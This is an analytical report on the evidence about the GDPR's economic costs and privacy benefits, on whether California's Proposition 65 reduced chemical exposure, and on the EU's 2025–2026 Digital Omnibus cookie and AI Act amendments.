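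Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies, but wrote that the company's known actions against privacy-invading apps came either well before the GDPR, in early 2017, or well after it, in late 2019. Kollnig and Binns reply that Google announced a purge in 2017 but carried it out in 2018. That timing also weakens one of the study's better pieces of evidence, that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as other apps (29.7 against 15.6 percent). The difference fits an effect of the GDPR, but Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

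The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because it also happened on Apple's store. Both stores gained around 200,000 apps a quarter until mid-2017 and about half as many by late 2018. The decline began before the law took effect. Developers who expected the GDPR might have abandoned projects early, but other changes in the app business could also have caused the decline.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had finished an app but decided not to release it. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer, so the true shares may be higher. The GDPR probably did lead developers to remove some apps, but "a third of all apps" is not a safe number to repeat. Kollnig and Binns think nobody can separate the law's effect from Google's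 without records that only Google has.

### Lost visits and unrecorded visits

The GDPR changed the website data used to study its effects. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) uses records from 1,084 dashboards in Adobe Analytics, a tool that counts visits and sales for website owners. Recorded page views and online sales revenue from European users fell by about 12 percent after the GDPR took effect.

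If a site recorded 100 visits before the GDPR and 88 afterward, it may have lost 12 visits, and therefore business. Alternatively, all 100 visitors may still be coming, and the law is working as intended because 12 of them now refuse to let Adobe count them.

Goldberg and colleagues could not observe the people who refused, so they calculated limits on how much of the decline each explanation could account for. Recorded visits fell further among people who came through an email or a display ad than among people who went to the site directly. Privacy rules make both kinds of marketing harder, so this pattern suggests that some visitors did stay away. Johnson's review puts the real loss of business at about 0.5 percent or more. The 12 percent is not an estimate of that loss.

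Summaries tend to omit this distinction. The Silicon Continent essay reports a 10 to 15 percent fall in "web traffic and online tracking" together. Other researchers, using different traffic data, have reported results ranging from a 15 percent drop in visits to almost no change. Johnson points out that it is unclear how their sources count people who refuse tracking.

Some of the feared damage did not occur. One study in his review found no change in how much new content news sites produced. Another found that a large publisher lost only a little advertising revenue, and the researchers attributed the small loss to most visitors giving consent. A third found no effect on the physical connections between internet networks.

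### Fewer suppliers, and a bigger share for Google

Most commercial websites use outside suppliers for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, and many of these suppliers receive data about the site's visitors. According to Silicon Continent's summary of a study by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers after the GDPR took effect, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining most.

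This is probably because websites that have to drop some suppliers keep the biggest ones. A small advertising company may offer much the same service as Google but is easier to do without. As a result, the companies that most worried Europe's regulators gained ground on their competitors. This result is awkward for the law's supporters, and it is missing from the story about annoying pop-ups.

Within a few months, the number of suppliers returned to its earlier level, and much of the increase in concentration faded. Johnson doubts that anyone can say how much the GDPR affected the rebound, since the industry was growing anyway and regulators were not yet fining it.

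Fines may also explain why foreign sites with few European visitors cut more suppliers than sites that mainly served Europeans, when both were viewed from a French internet address. An American newspaper with a handful of French readers earned little from their data but risked a fine based on its worldwide revenue, so it had good reason to stop collecting the data. European sites, which had more to lose by complying, did less to protect European readers.

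### Profits, and a review that Amazon paid for

Studies of company accounts also find losses, mostly modest and concentrated in certain industries. One that Johnson describes compared nearly 267,000 European and American firms and found no clear effect on profit margins overall, but a 1.9 percent reduction in data-intensive industries such as banking and communications. Smaller firms generally did worse than large ones. In an annual survey of German companies, 35 percent said that data protection rules hampered their innovation and 4.7 percent said the opposite.

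Amazon (2025) gave a higher figure on its European news site, reporting that companies exposed to the GDPR suffered an average 8 percent drop in profits and a 2 percent drop in sales. Its source was a review of the research, Decarolis and Firullo (2025), in *Unlocking growth*, published with the law firm Clifford Chance. The review's opening pages acknowledge Amazon's financial support. Amazon's article calls the review "a new study" and does not mention this funding.

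The 8 percent figure seems to come from independent research on almost 700,000 firms in 61 countries, which compared companies by how much their industry sold to the EU. Much of the review consists of published work of this kind, and its overall conclusion is close to that of Johnson's review, which the nonprofit National Bureau of Economic Research funded. Amazon's funding matters more for the new material, a set of interviews with industry experts, because readers cannot check whether a review with a different sponsor would have heard from different people.

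Decarolis and Firullo recommend more consistent enforcement and simpler certification for small companies, but their review does not call for scrapping the GDPR. They also trace most problems with cookie banners to the ePrivacy Directive.

### The 20 percent in Draghi's speech

In a speech in Brussels on September 16, 2025, Mario Draghi, who wrote an influential 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, called for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR. He said that the law had "raised the cost of data by about 20%" for European firms compared with American ones (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, 2025). PPC Land reported that he also called for a pause in the next stage of the AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as health care, "until we better understand the drawbacks."

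The number matches a result in Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024). *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* uses seven years of records on companies' data storage and computing from a global cloud-computing provider, which Johnson identifies as Microsoft. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and did 15 percent less processing.

To estimate a cost from these two findings, Demirer and colleagues modeled firms as combining data and computation to make their products, much as a bakery combines flour and oven time. They then calculated how much the price of data would have to rise for firms to cut back as these had. Firms cannot easily replace data with computation, so only a fairly large increase would make them change the mix. The estimate was 20 percent, which means that European firms behaved as if data had become that much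 more expensive, not that they were billed for it.

Draghi left out the next result in the summary, which is that overall production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 percent, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. If a company spends €10,000 of its €1 million budget on data, a 20 percent increase in data costs adds €2,000, or 0.2 percent of the total. In a February 2026 revision, Demirer and colleagues raised the estimates slightly, to 22 percent for data and 0.1 to 0.6 percent for production.

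Draghi quoted the 20 percent figure correctly but used it to support a different claim. He said that training AI models requires huge amounts of public web data and that legal uncertainty over its use was delaying AI in Europe. "Research backs this up," he continued, and cited the figure. The study used cloud records of companies' routine data storage and processing, and did not test whether doubts about web data delayed any AI model.

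The small effect on production costs is an average, and a company whose main business is data would face a much larger increase than a furniture manufacturer. The average also leaves out start-ups that never opened. Quoting only the 0.1 percent would mislead an audience about AI companies as much as quoting only the 20 percent would mislead one about the economy.

Even if the GDPR's cost were large, that would not show that it is why Europe trails the United States in technology. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argues that other causes matter more, according to PPC Land's article on the venture study. She points to Europe's divided markets, shortage of investment capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting talent from abroad.

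### What people gained

Johnson acknowledges that economists have measured the GDPR's side effects more often than its intended effects. Studies of company profits cannot detect gains in privacy, so counting the studies that find harm to firms is a poor way to judge whether the law was worth it.

Some results are evidence of both costs and benefits. Draghi's cost figure is based on the 26 percent fall in stored data, but the GDPR also requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. If much of the deleted data was personal, the law was having its intended effect. The fall in stored data also grew over time, unlike the brief reduction in website suppliers.

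The improvement on phones was small. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps that asked for at least one kind of sensitive data fell from about 50 percent before the GDPR to 44 percent afterward, though part of that decline had started earlier. In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) examined nearly two million Android apps. They found limited change in how many contained other companies' tracking software, and a few large companies still received most of the data.

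*Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* found that after the GDPR, foreign apps took up more of the top places in Apple's download charts in EU countries, and European apps took up fewer. Many people had predicted that strict European rules would shut out foreign products. The study covered 27,745 pairs of exporting and importing countries over 26 months. The shift affected about 7 percent of the places in the top 30 free apps, worth some $62 million a year, according to a summary by one of the researchers, *Impact of GDPR on data privacy and global digital trade* (Thunderbird School of Global Management, 2024).

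The researchers think people became more willing to try foreign apps once European law protected their data in those apps too. The shift was larger for free apps, which tend to collect more data, and in countries where people care more about privacy, which supports this explanation. They found little sign that the cost of compliance had made European apps worse. If they are right, the law gave users something they valued. But it did not help European developers, so anyone who judges the GDPR by the success of European technology companies could count the same result against it.

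Few researchers have tried to express the GDPR's benefits in money. Before the law took effect, two economists asked Polish university students how much they would pay for four of the rights it would give them, such as having their data deleted. The answers added up to €6.50 a month, which would be about €35 billion a year for 450 million people. PPC Land, without naming a source, puts European companies' annual spending on compliance at €16 billion, less than half that amount. The comparison is too weak to settle anything, because students in one country are not typical Europeans, none of them had to pay, and compliance spending leaves out missing apps and lost investment.

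In 2025, the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, looked only at the duty to tell people when someone has stolen their data. It estimated that this duty had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft across the EU. The CNIL has an interest in showing that the law it enforces works, but the effect is plausible. An earlier American study, which Johnson cites, found that similar state laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1 percent.

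Privacy is hard to price because people seldom buy it separately. There is no market price, for example, for keeping an illness from an employer. People may not pay what they say they would, and their behavior is a poor guide to how much they value privacy if they cannot see where their data goes. Norwegian researchers surveyed students each year from 2018 to 2020 and found that they felt no more in control of their data than before. This could mean that the GDPR did not help them, or that it protected them in ways they did not notice.

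The number of reported breaches doesn't reliably show whether the GDPR has made people's data safer. The law gives companies a reason to protect data better, which should reduce breaches, but it also makes them look for breaches and report them, so the official count could rise even as data became safer.

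## Evidence on whether Proposition 65 reduced chemical exposure

The benefits of Proposition 65 are easier to measure than those of the GDPR, because many of the chemicals on California's list leave traces in people's blood and urine. If manufacturers have removed those chemicals to avoid a warning (*reformulation*), the levels in people's bodies should have fallen, whether or not shoppers read the labels.

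Manufacturers can also print a warning instead of changing their products. The Los Angeles Times (2020) described a business owner named Plesent who had switched to natural ingredients, then worried that he could be sued over one of them, a compound found in carrots and hops. California had listed the compound because male rats developed kidney tumors after researchers force-fed them large amounts for up to two years. Plesent added a warning, saying, "We do not wish to fight against California." The newspaper reported that companies in every consumer sector were also adding warnings without testing their products or trying to change them, because they feared lawsuits more than they feared alarming customers.

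To find out whether the law has also made products safer, researchers have measured chemicals in people's bodies and asked companies how they responded.

### Eleven chemicals before and after listing

The main test uses *biomonitoring*, the measurement of chemicals in people's blood or urine. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed samples that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected between 1999 and 2016 for NHANES, its national health survey. The survey examines about 5,000 new people a year at 15 locations. Its public data do not show where participants live, but the researchers got permission to compare Californians with participants in the rest of the country.

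The study covered 37 chemicals. California listed 11 of them before the survey period, 11 during it and 4 afterward. The other 11 were unlisted but related to listed chemicals. The study could compare levels before and after listing only for the 11 chemicals listed during the survey period.

For these, Knox and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the method behind many of the GDPR studies. In simplified form, their model was:

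ln(concentration) = a + b × listed + c × California + d × (listed × California) + personal characteristics

"Listed" is 1 for samples from the year of listing onward and 0 for earlier ones, and "California" is 1 for California residents. The change in levels after listing is b for other Americans and b + d for Californians, so d is the difference between the two changes. The model also adjusts for age, sex, income and ethnicity, and for smoking where it is a source of the chemical.

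The table converts the results to percentages, rounded to the nearest 5. The first five chemicals are phthalates, most of which manufacturers use to soften plastic.

| Chemical | Listing year used | Change outside California | Change in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBP | 2005 | −40% | −35% |
| DEHP | 2003 | −35% | −35% |
| DnBP | 2005 | −35% | −25% |
| DiDP | 2007 | no clear change | no clear change |
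| DiNP | 2013 | +35% | +65% |
| Bisphenol A (BPA) | 2013 | −40% | −35% |
| Chloroform | 2009 | −20% | −20% |
| Toluene | 2009 | −20% | −20% |
| Acrylamide | 2011 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Cyanide | 2013 | +20% | +20% |
| Naphthalene | 2002 | +50% | +65% |

Levels of six of the eleven chemicals fell after listing, but average levels did not fall significantly faster in California than elsewhere for any of them. In a difference-in-differences study, this would normally mean that the law had no effect.

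Finding no difference in exposure between California and other states could also mean that the law had the same effect everywhere. A company that removes BPA from a bottle because of Proposition 65 will probably sell the new bottle in Nevada too. Exposure then falls in both states, so comparing them shows no difference. Economists studying the GDPR had the same trouble because some American companies applied its rules in the United States.

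Without a usable comparison group, the remaining evidence is the decline itself. This evidence is weak because the model doesn't account for a trend that was already under way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical's level was 100 in 2003 and fell by 4 points every year until 2016, and California listed it in 2013. The average level is 82 for 2003–2012 and 54 for 2013–2016, a drop of 34 percent "after listing," although the rate of decline didn't change in 2013. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the declines in chloroform and toluene may have come before the listing dates they used.

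The same method can also obscure a decline. The table shows an increase for DiNP because its level had risen for years before California listed it. In the national data, the median then fell by 65 percent between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 survey rounds, just as companies' one-year deadline to comply passed. A sudden drop at that point is more suggestive of an effect than a steady decline, though this one rests on a single round of data.

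Naphthalene is a poor test because only one year of data predates its listing, and because it comes from mothballs, attached garages and wildfire smoke as well as consumer products.

### Chemicals that fell without a listing

Exposure to a chemical can fall for many reasons unrelated to California. The CDC mostly monitors chemicals that already worry health officials, which are also the ones that governments restrict and consumers avoid. Exposure also fell for 11 of the 15 chemicals that California had not listed by the end of the survey period. These included parabens, which are preservatives that many shoppers look for on ingredient lists, and PFOA, an industrial chemical that manufacturers agreed to phase out after negotiations with the federal Environmental Protection Agency.

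Dinerstein (2024) used these figures against the law in *Toxic Avenger or Label Overlord*. He is director of medicine at the American Council on Science and Health, which often defends the safety of chemicals and consumer products. He pointed out that 14 of the 22 listed chemicals in the study (64 percent) had declined, compared with 11 of the 15 unlisted ones (73 percent).

The council has had financial ties to industry. In 2013 the magazine Mother Jones published leaked documents showing that its donors included Chevron, Coca-Cola and Bayer CropScience. Dinerstein's counts are nevertheless correct, and a defender of Proposition 65 has to explain them. (He does make a mistake about mercury, which he describes as rising. It was falling nationwide, but Californians had more of it, probably because they eat more fish.)

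The counts are weaker evidence against the law than they seem. Six of the 11 unlisted chemicals that declined were PFAS, the industrial family that includes PFOA. They probably fell together, so counting them as six separate cases is misleading. Without them, 5 of 9 unlisted chemicals declined, or 56 percent, and a slightly larger share of the listed chemicals declined. Both comparisons include too few chemicals to be much use for judging the law.

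Californians had lower average levels of 18 of the 37 chemicals than other Americans, and higher levels of only 4. Lower levels were about as common among unlisted chemicals as among those listed under Proposition 65, which weakens the case for crediting the law.

Diesel regulation clearly explains one part of the gap. California listed diesel exhaust in 1990, and the state's air regulator later adopted strict limits on diesel engines. Diesel emissions in the state fell by 78 percent between 1990 and 2014, far more than if they had followed the national trend, and Californians had lower levels of several diesel-related chemicals. The survey can therefore detect a state policy's effect if it is large and mostly confined to the state. A warning law would probably have a smaller effect than direct regulation like the engine limits.

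The survey measures only a small fraction of the more than 850 chemicals on California's list. Because the CDC designed it to describe the whole country, it can also miss local improvements. Knox and colleagues write that Proposition 65 reduced measured emissions of ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas, but the people who benefited lived near the facilities that released it, and a national sample would include very few of them.

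Knox works at the Silent Spring Institute, a research nonprofit whose press release about the study was more confident than the paper. *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024), the press release, says "it does" in answer to whether the law works. The paper says it was difficult to attribute the changes to Proposition 65, even though many of the trends were consistent with an effect.

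The institute also has an interest in the law, because part of the study's funding came from Proposition 65 cases in which the parties had directed money to the institute in place of civil penalties. This is a good reason to rely on the paper rather than the press release, but a weaker reason to doubt the data, since the samples came from the CDC and the researchers reported the chemicals whose levels did not decline.

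### When a similar chemical takes its place

The strongest sign that companies responded to listings is that some apparently replaced the listed chemicals with close relatives. After California listed DnBP in 2005, its levels in people fell. Meanwhile, the median level of DiBP, a similar but unlisted phthalate, rose by 240 percent between 2001–02 and 2015–16. Similarly, DEHP levels fell after its 2003 listing, while DiNP levels rose until California listed DiNP as well.

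The data look more consistent with companies checking their ingredients against a list of names than with people becoming more worried about phthalates in general. If general worry had been the cause, both members of each pair should have declined.

California's list may not have caused the change, though. A 2008 federal law banned DEHP, DnBP and BBP in children's toys but not DiBP, which gave manufacturers much the same reason to switch. The case for California's influence is strongest for DEHP, because private enforcers brought many well-publicized lawsuits over it and companies settled by agreeing to reformulate their products. Even so, enforcers were still finding targets two decades later, when LA Girl settled a DEHP claim for $65,000.

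BPA, which manufacturers have used in plastic bottles, food can linings and receipt paper, is the best-known example of replacement. Its median level fell by 15 percent between the last two rounds of the survey, while the median level of bisphenol S (BPS), a common substitute, rose by 20 percent. The BPS figure is uncertain because the survey had measured BPS only in those two rounds, and the average increase in the researchers' model could be due to chance. But other researchers found that BPS levels rose among pregnant women in the United States between 2006 and 2019, so the replacement was probably real.

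The decline in BPA has other possible causes. The federal Food and Drug Administration stopped allowing it in baby bottles in 2012, after manufacturers had already stopped using it in them. "BPA-free" had also become a selling point.

The replacements reduce the benefit of the original listing by an unknown amount. Knox and colleagues measured chemicals, not illness, so their data cannot show whether people are better off with less BPA and more BPS. California listed BPS for reproductive harm about ten years after BPA, and companies have had to warn about it only since the end of 2024. LexBlog reports that state regulators are considering whether to list a whole class of bisphenols, which would make it harder for companies to avoid a warning by switching from one bisphenol to another.

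### What companies say they changed

Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, also conducted 32 interviews with business leaders, according to the institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025). The interviewees worked at large manufacturers and retailers in more than a dozen sectors, including clothing, cleaning products and health care. The interviews covered set topics but allowed open-ended answers. Ohayon, Polsky and Schwarzman published the results in Environmental Science & Technology in February 2025.

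In 25 of the 32 interviews (78 percent), people said that Proposition 65 had led companies to reformulate products. Of the manufacturers, 63 percent said the law also led to changes in products they sold outside California. This supports the idea that the law's effects spread across the country, in which case comparing Californians with other Americans would miss them.

The law also affected suppliers. According to Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows*, 69 percent of those interviewed used the law to request ingredient information from their suppliers, and several had dropped suppliers that would not remove listed chemicals. A large retailer can thus change the ingredients of products whose makers have never received a notice from California. Some companies also tried to guess which chemicals the state would list next and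 reformulated in advance. If many did, part of the law's effect fell in the "before" period of Knox and colleagues' model.

Ohayon said the biggest reason companies reformulated was reluctance to put a cancer warning on a product. Companies also wanted to avoid lawsuits. The state's safe harbor levels are expressed as the amount of a chemical a person takes in, and interviewees found it unclear what concentration in a product these levels allowed. About 41 percent therefore chose to eliminate listed chemicals instead of reducing them to a permitted level. DeMuro (2025) reports in *What does California's new OEHHA director envision for Prop 65* that the agency's new director, Kristina Thayer, hopes to expand its capacity to set safe harbor levels and to publish more guidance.

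The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, objects to this kind of caution. Its spokesman told Ajasa, in *California's chemical warning labels are everywhere. A study finds they're working*, that a chemical's presence does not necessarily make a product harmful. That is true, and the law's exposure thresholds reflect it. But if companies remove chemicals even below those thresholds because they are unsure whether their products exceed them, some reformulation may cost money without making anyone safer.

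The percentages in the interview study come from 32 conversations and can't be generalized to American industry. *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They're Quietly Dropping Them*, in Scientific American, reports that the companies included top-earning brands and leading makers of "green" cleaning products. Such companies have chemists on staff and reputations to protect, and a green cleaning brand would struggle to sell a spray with a cancer warning. Companies that had removed chemicals may also have been more willing to talk than companies that had printed labels. The researchers kept the companies anonymous, which probably made people more candid but prevents anyone from checking their answers.

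A "yes" in an interview also doesn't show how much a company changed, since it could have reformulated one shampoo and put warnings on the rest of its products. This may be why the interviews differ so much from the reporting in the Los Angeles Times, which found companies adding warnings without trying to reformulate. Large brands may reformulate more while smaller firms like Plesent's label more, but neither source has the data to test this.

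Before the interviews came out, two of the three researchers, Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), had argued in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* that Proposition 65 had reduced toxic exposures despite the ridicule its warnings attract.

Settlements and lawsuits provide some evidence that does not depend on companies' memories. A legislative analysis of California's new settlement law, in the CalMatters file on the bill, quotes a letter from the state's attorney general. The letter credits enforcement with significantly reducing lead and other toxic chemicals in products including infant formula, children's jewelry, ceramic tableware and bounce houses. But the attorney general enforces Proposition 65, and the letter gives no measurements, so it does not show how much exposure fell. Chemists could find out by testing the same products before and after a settlement.

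### Settlements and lawyers' fees

The California Attorney General's *Annual Settlement Reports* cover Proposition 65 settlements from 2000 onward, with yearly summaries up to 2019. In 2015, companies paid about $26 million in 582 private settlements, an average of roughly $45,000. About two-thirds of the money went to attorney fees and costs.

Attorney fees were a smaller share of the settlement in at least one case that the state brought. A seafood company, PAFCO, agreed to pay a $172,000 penalty and $76,000 in attorney fees over lead and cadmium, according to JD Supra's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead*. Fees made up 31 percent of that total, compared with 80 percent in LA Girl's private settlement. Two cases can't establish a general difference, but they fit the complaint that private enforcement often benefits lawyers more than the public.

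California's legislature has largely accepted that complaint. An Assembly committee's analysis in the CalMatters file describes "unscrupulous actors" who sue for quick settlements with ample fees, though it adds that many suits concern real violations. Another analysis, also from CalMatters, lists settlements to which the attorney general had objected. The attorney general believed that one, with Bumble Bee Foods, allowed mercury exposure to increase without a warning. In another, over benzene in propane tanks, the warnings would never have reached the consumer. Judges approved both. These cases are also anecdotes, picked by the attorney general to support a bill, so they show that courts approved some bad settlements but not how many.

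The $26 million comes to less than a dollar a year for each Californian, but settlements are only part of the cost. Companies also pay their own lawyers, test products, print labels and find new ingredients, and nobody publishes a total for this spending. CalChamber (2024) complained that when OEHHA estimated the cost of its new short-form labels, it counted only manufacturers, not the distributors and retailers who must pass the new wording along the supply chain.

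### Coffee and acrylamide

Some of the most public disputes over the law have been about acrylamide, which forms when people roast coffee or fry or bake starchy foods. It causes cancer in laboratory animals. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that Starbucks and other coffee sellers had failed to prove that the amount in coffee was low enough to need no warning. The prospect of cancer warnings on coffee caused an outcry, and in 2019 OEHHA exempted coffee after concluding that drinking it posed no significant cancer risk.

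The National Law Review reports that in 2025 a federal district court found the required warnings about acrylamide in food unconstitutional, because scientists disagree about the risk and the state may not make businesses repeat a disputed claim. The court permanently barred the attorney general and private enforcers from enforcing the requirement, and the attorney general appealed. A trade group brought a similar challenge to warnings about diethanolamine, a cosmetics ingredient over which private enforcers filed more than 100 lawsuits in 2025. In June 2026 the attorney general agreed to a judgment in the group's favor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026).

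Among the chemicals Knox and colleagues studied, acrylamide comes closest to the critics' picture of Proposition 65. It led to warnings and years of litigation, but people's levels of it showed no clear change. One reason may be that cooking creates acrylamide, so companies cannot simply leave it out of a recipe, and people also produce it when they cook at home. Manufacturers can sometimes reduce it, as several potato chip companies agreed to do in a 2008 settlement. But a warning law is likely to work better on an ingredient that a company can replace, such as a plastic softener, than on a by-product of roasting coffee.

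### Ignored, costly or ineffective

Evidence on whether shoppers ignore the labels is hard to find. Legal scholars have written about warning fatigue since at least the 1990s, but nobody seems to have measured how many people in a store notice a Proposition 65 warning, understand it or buy something else because of it. The kettle owner and the pet-bed customer who asked about their warnings had noticed them, but such customers may be rare.

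Critics disagree about what the labels do. Some expect people to ignore them. *OEHHA's Prop 65 Fact Sheet Needs a 2026 Update*, by the law firm Steptoe, argues instead that the warnings mislead people into thinking that a product causes cancer. Both could be true, but only of different shoppers. The companies that reformulated to avoid a warning presumably thought that some customers would read it.

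The complaint about cost has better support, particularly when it concerns private enforcement. Lawyers receive most of the settlement money, and OEHHA's inquiries found companies that could not identify an exposure that required their warnings. It is unclear whether the total cost is too high, because nobody has estimated how much illness the law prevented.

Proposition 65 has probably had some effect. Settlements require companies to change products, large companies say they have changed others voluntarily, and the shifts from one phthalate to another look like the result of those decisions. But the data do not show how much of the decline in any chemical was due to Proposition 65, and in several cases people were exposed to more of a similar chemical instead.

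## The European Union's attempt to reduce cookie banners, 2025–2026

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, responded to complaints about cookie banners by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the AI Act and several other digital laws. The package would have reduced the number of banners and let people set their cookie preferences in the browser. It would also have delayed parts of the AI Act and made it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. Within a year, the AI Act delays were in force, and national governments had removed the browser setting from their version of the remaining amendments.

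A single case like this can show the order of events and the reasons people gave, but not whether annoyance with banners caused the outcome. There is no second package, identical except for the cookie rules, to compare it with, and people's stated reasons may differ from their real ones. The order of events can still rule out some explanations, which helps here because the two halves of the package moved at very different speeds.

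### What the Commission proposed

The Commission divided the package into two bills. One postpones and adjusts parts of the AI Act. The other amends laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity, and contains the proposals on cookies and AI training. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the 27 national governments negotiate, must both approve each bill. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) covers the bills' progress up to October 2026.

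The proposed Article 88a would move the cookie rule into the GDPR wherever personal data are involved. Websites would no longer need consent for certain low-risk purposes, such as counting their own visitors or keeping a service secure. Sites that still needed consent would have to let visitors refuse with one click, and could not ask again within six months of a refusal.

Article 88b would have obliged websites to obey consent signals from browsers or operating systems. According to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* (2026), websites would have had two years to accept such signals and browsers four years to offer them. Media companies could have kept asking for consent from visitors whose browsers had already refused it. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the bills, justifies this exemption by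 citing the importance of a diverse press. The Commission also considered making refusal the default, which 69 percent of Europeans had favored in a 2016 survey, but rejected this because it wanted enough data to remain available.

EU lawmakers had already mentioned browser settings when they rewrote the cookie rule in 2009, and in 2017 the Commission proposed a regulation that included a browser-level option. Lawmakers, industry and civil society could not agree on the regulation, and the Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025. A voluntary "cookie pledge" for companies, announced in 2023, had not caught on either.

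The Commission wanted to confirm that companies can rely on "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data. This GDPR ground lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. BEUC, a European consumer organization, pointed out that this could undercut the cookie reform. The new cookie article would apply only to personal data, so a narrower definition might leave many cookies outside it.

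### How officials and the press presented the cookie changes

At the launch, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that "we have spent too much of our time accepting or rejecting cookies" (Guardian, quoted in Heer 2026, *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*). Her colleague Michael McGrath told reporters that people would now be able to accept or refuse with one click, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. TechRepublic's *EU Unveils 'Simpler' Digital Rules and New Business Wallets* called the cookie reform one of the most visible changes for everyday users. Maruccia's *Europe wants to kill the cookie pop-ups they created*, published by TechSpot, said the "annoying deluge" of banners might be coming to an end.

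The Commission was open about the rest of the package. Its factsheet, *Digital Package* (2025), mentions AI in the heading, opens with savings of up to €5 billion for businesses by 2029, and lists better access to data before the cookie changes. The Guardian article that included Virkkunen's remark also reported accusations of a "massive rollback" of digital protections.

### Where the €5 billion came from

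The working document lists the savings the Commission expected from each measure. The table groups the savings for businesses and adds up the yearly savings over three years.

| Measure | Savings for businesses by 2029 (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Cookie rules | 2,460 |
| Delays and other changes to the AI Act | up to 1,288 |
| Lighter rules for custom-made cloud services | 1,016 |
| Everything else | up to 287 |
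| Total | up to 5,051 |

Nearly half of the total therefore comes from cookie banners. (The European Commission's *Digital package*, a page of questions and answers, calls the €5 billion "one-off savings," but about four-fifths of it consists of yearly savings.) The Commission calculated the cookie part as follows:

10 million websites × 41% with a banner × 50% able to remove it × €400 a year = €820 million a year

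The €400 figure comes from a 2014 estimate that complying with the cookie rule cost €900 per website. The Commission adjusted this to €1,200 for inflation and spread it over three years, the assumed life of a website. When the Commission asked businesses about their costs, small firms reported €100 to €2,000 a year, while one trade association put the cost for a medium-sized publisher at €100,000 to €500,000. Because the answers varied so widely, the true average could be much higher or lower than €400.

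The assumption that half of these sites could remove their banners is harder to defend. Using a 2020 Deloitte study, the Commission estimated that 60 percent of cookies would no longer need consent. But a site has to ask for consent if even one of its cookies requires it. A shop with six exempt cookies and four advertising cookies would keep its banner and save very little. If only a fifth of the sites could remove their banners, the cookie saving would fall to €328 million a year and the package's total to about €3.6 billion.

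The calculation also assumes that the new rules apply from early 2027. But Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027, and the governments' version would then give member states 24 months to write the cookie rules into national law. Few companies could therefore save anything on banners before 2029.

The €5 billion excludes any savings from Article 88b, whose browser signals would mainly save users' time. The Commission estimated that time separately. It assumed 3.5 seconds per banner, about half of what Farronato and colleagues measured in their American experiment, and estimated a total of 334 million hours a year across the EU. It valued an hour of leisure at 30 to 70 percent of the average wage, which put the cost of that time at €3.4 to €5.6 billion a year.

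It estimated that browser signals would recover about €500 million of that. The working document gives the number of users in this calculation as 200 million in the text and 50 million in the table. The €500 million estimate matches the 50 million figure, while 200 million users would bring the gain to about €2 billion a year. Either way, governments could delete Article 88b without reducing the savings that the Commission had advertised.

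### One bill passes and the other stalls

The AI bill became law in eight months. Parliament and the Council adopted it on July 8, 2026, and it was in force by the end of the month. Rijo explains that it moved the duties for "high-risk" AI in fields such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by safety law, those duties now start in August 2028. Companies with generative AI already on the market got four more months, until December 2, 2026, to mark its output as AI-generated. The bill also tightened the law by banning "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

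The two cookie articles were in the data bill, which moved more slowly. On June 1, Cyprus, then chairing the Council's negotiations, asked the governments' ambassadors whether to keep the browser signal. Its note, *Guidance for further work* (Council of the EU, 2026), calls Article 88b the "sole element" of the Commission's proposal meant to concretely simplify things for users. It also records that many governments complained about the lack of an impact assessment, the formal study of likely effects that the Commission normally publishes with an EU bill.

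The ambassadors met on June 8, and by June 11 Cyprus had deleted the article. Cyprus explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) that governments had found too little evidence about the economic and human rights effects and saw technical problems. It acknowledged that a central setting would have benefited users, but concluded that governments could not take an informed position without an impact assessment.

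On October 21 the governments agreed on their position, which *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes. The consent rule would stay in the ePrivacy Directive, with more exemptions. A website would not need consent to compile anonymous statistics about its own visitors or to measure the performance of advertisements matched to the page rather than to the reader. Tracking people across websites would still require consent. Visitors could refuse with one click, and a site would have to wait four months before asking again, instead of the six the Commission had wanted. Companies could rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, but people would have a right to object.

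Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against this position, according to a netzpolitik.org report cited by Cornelißen. Part of Germany's main complaint was weak protection of trade secrets, which is unrelated to cookies.

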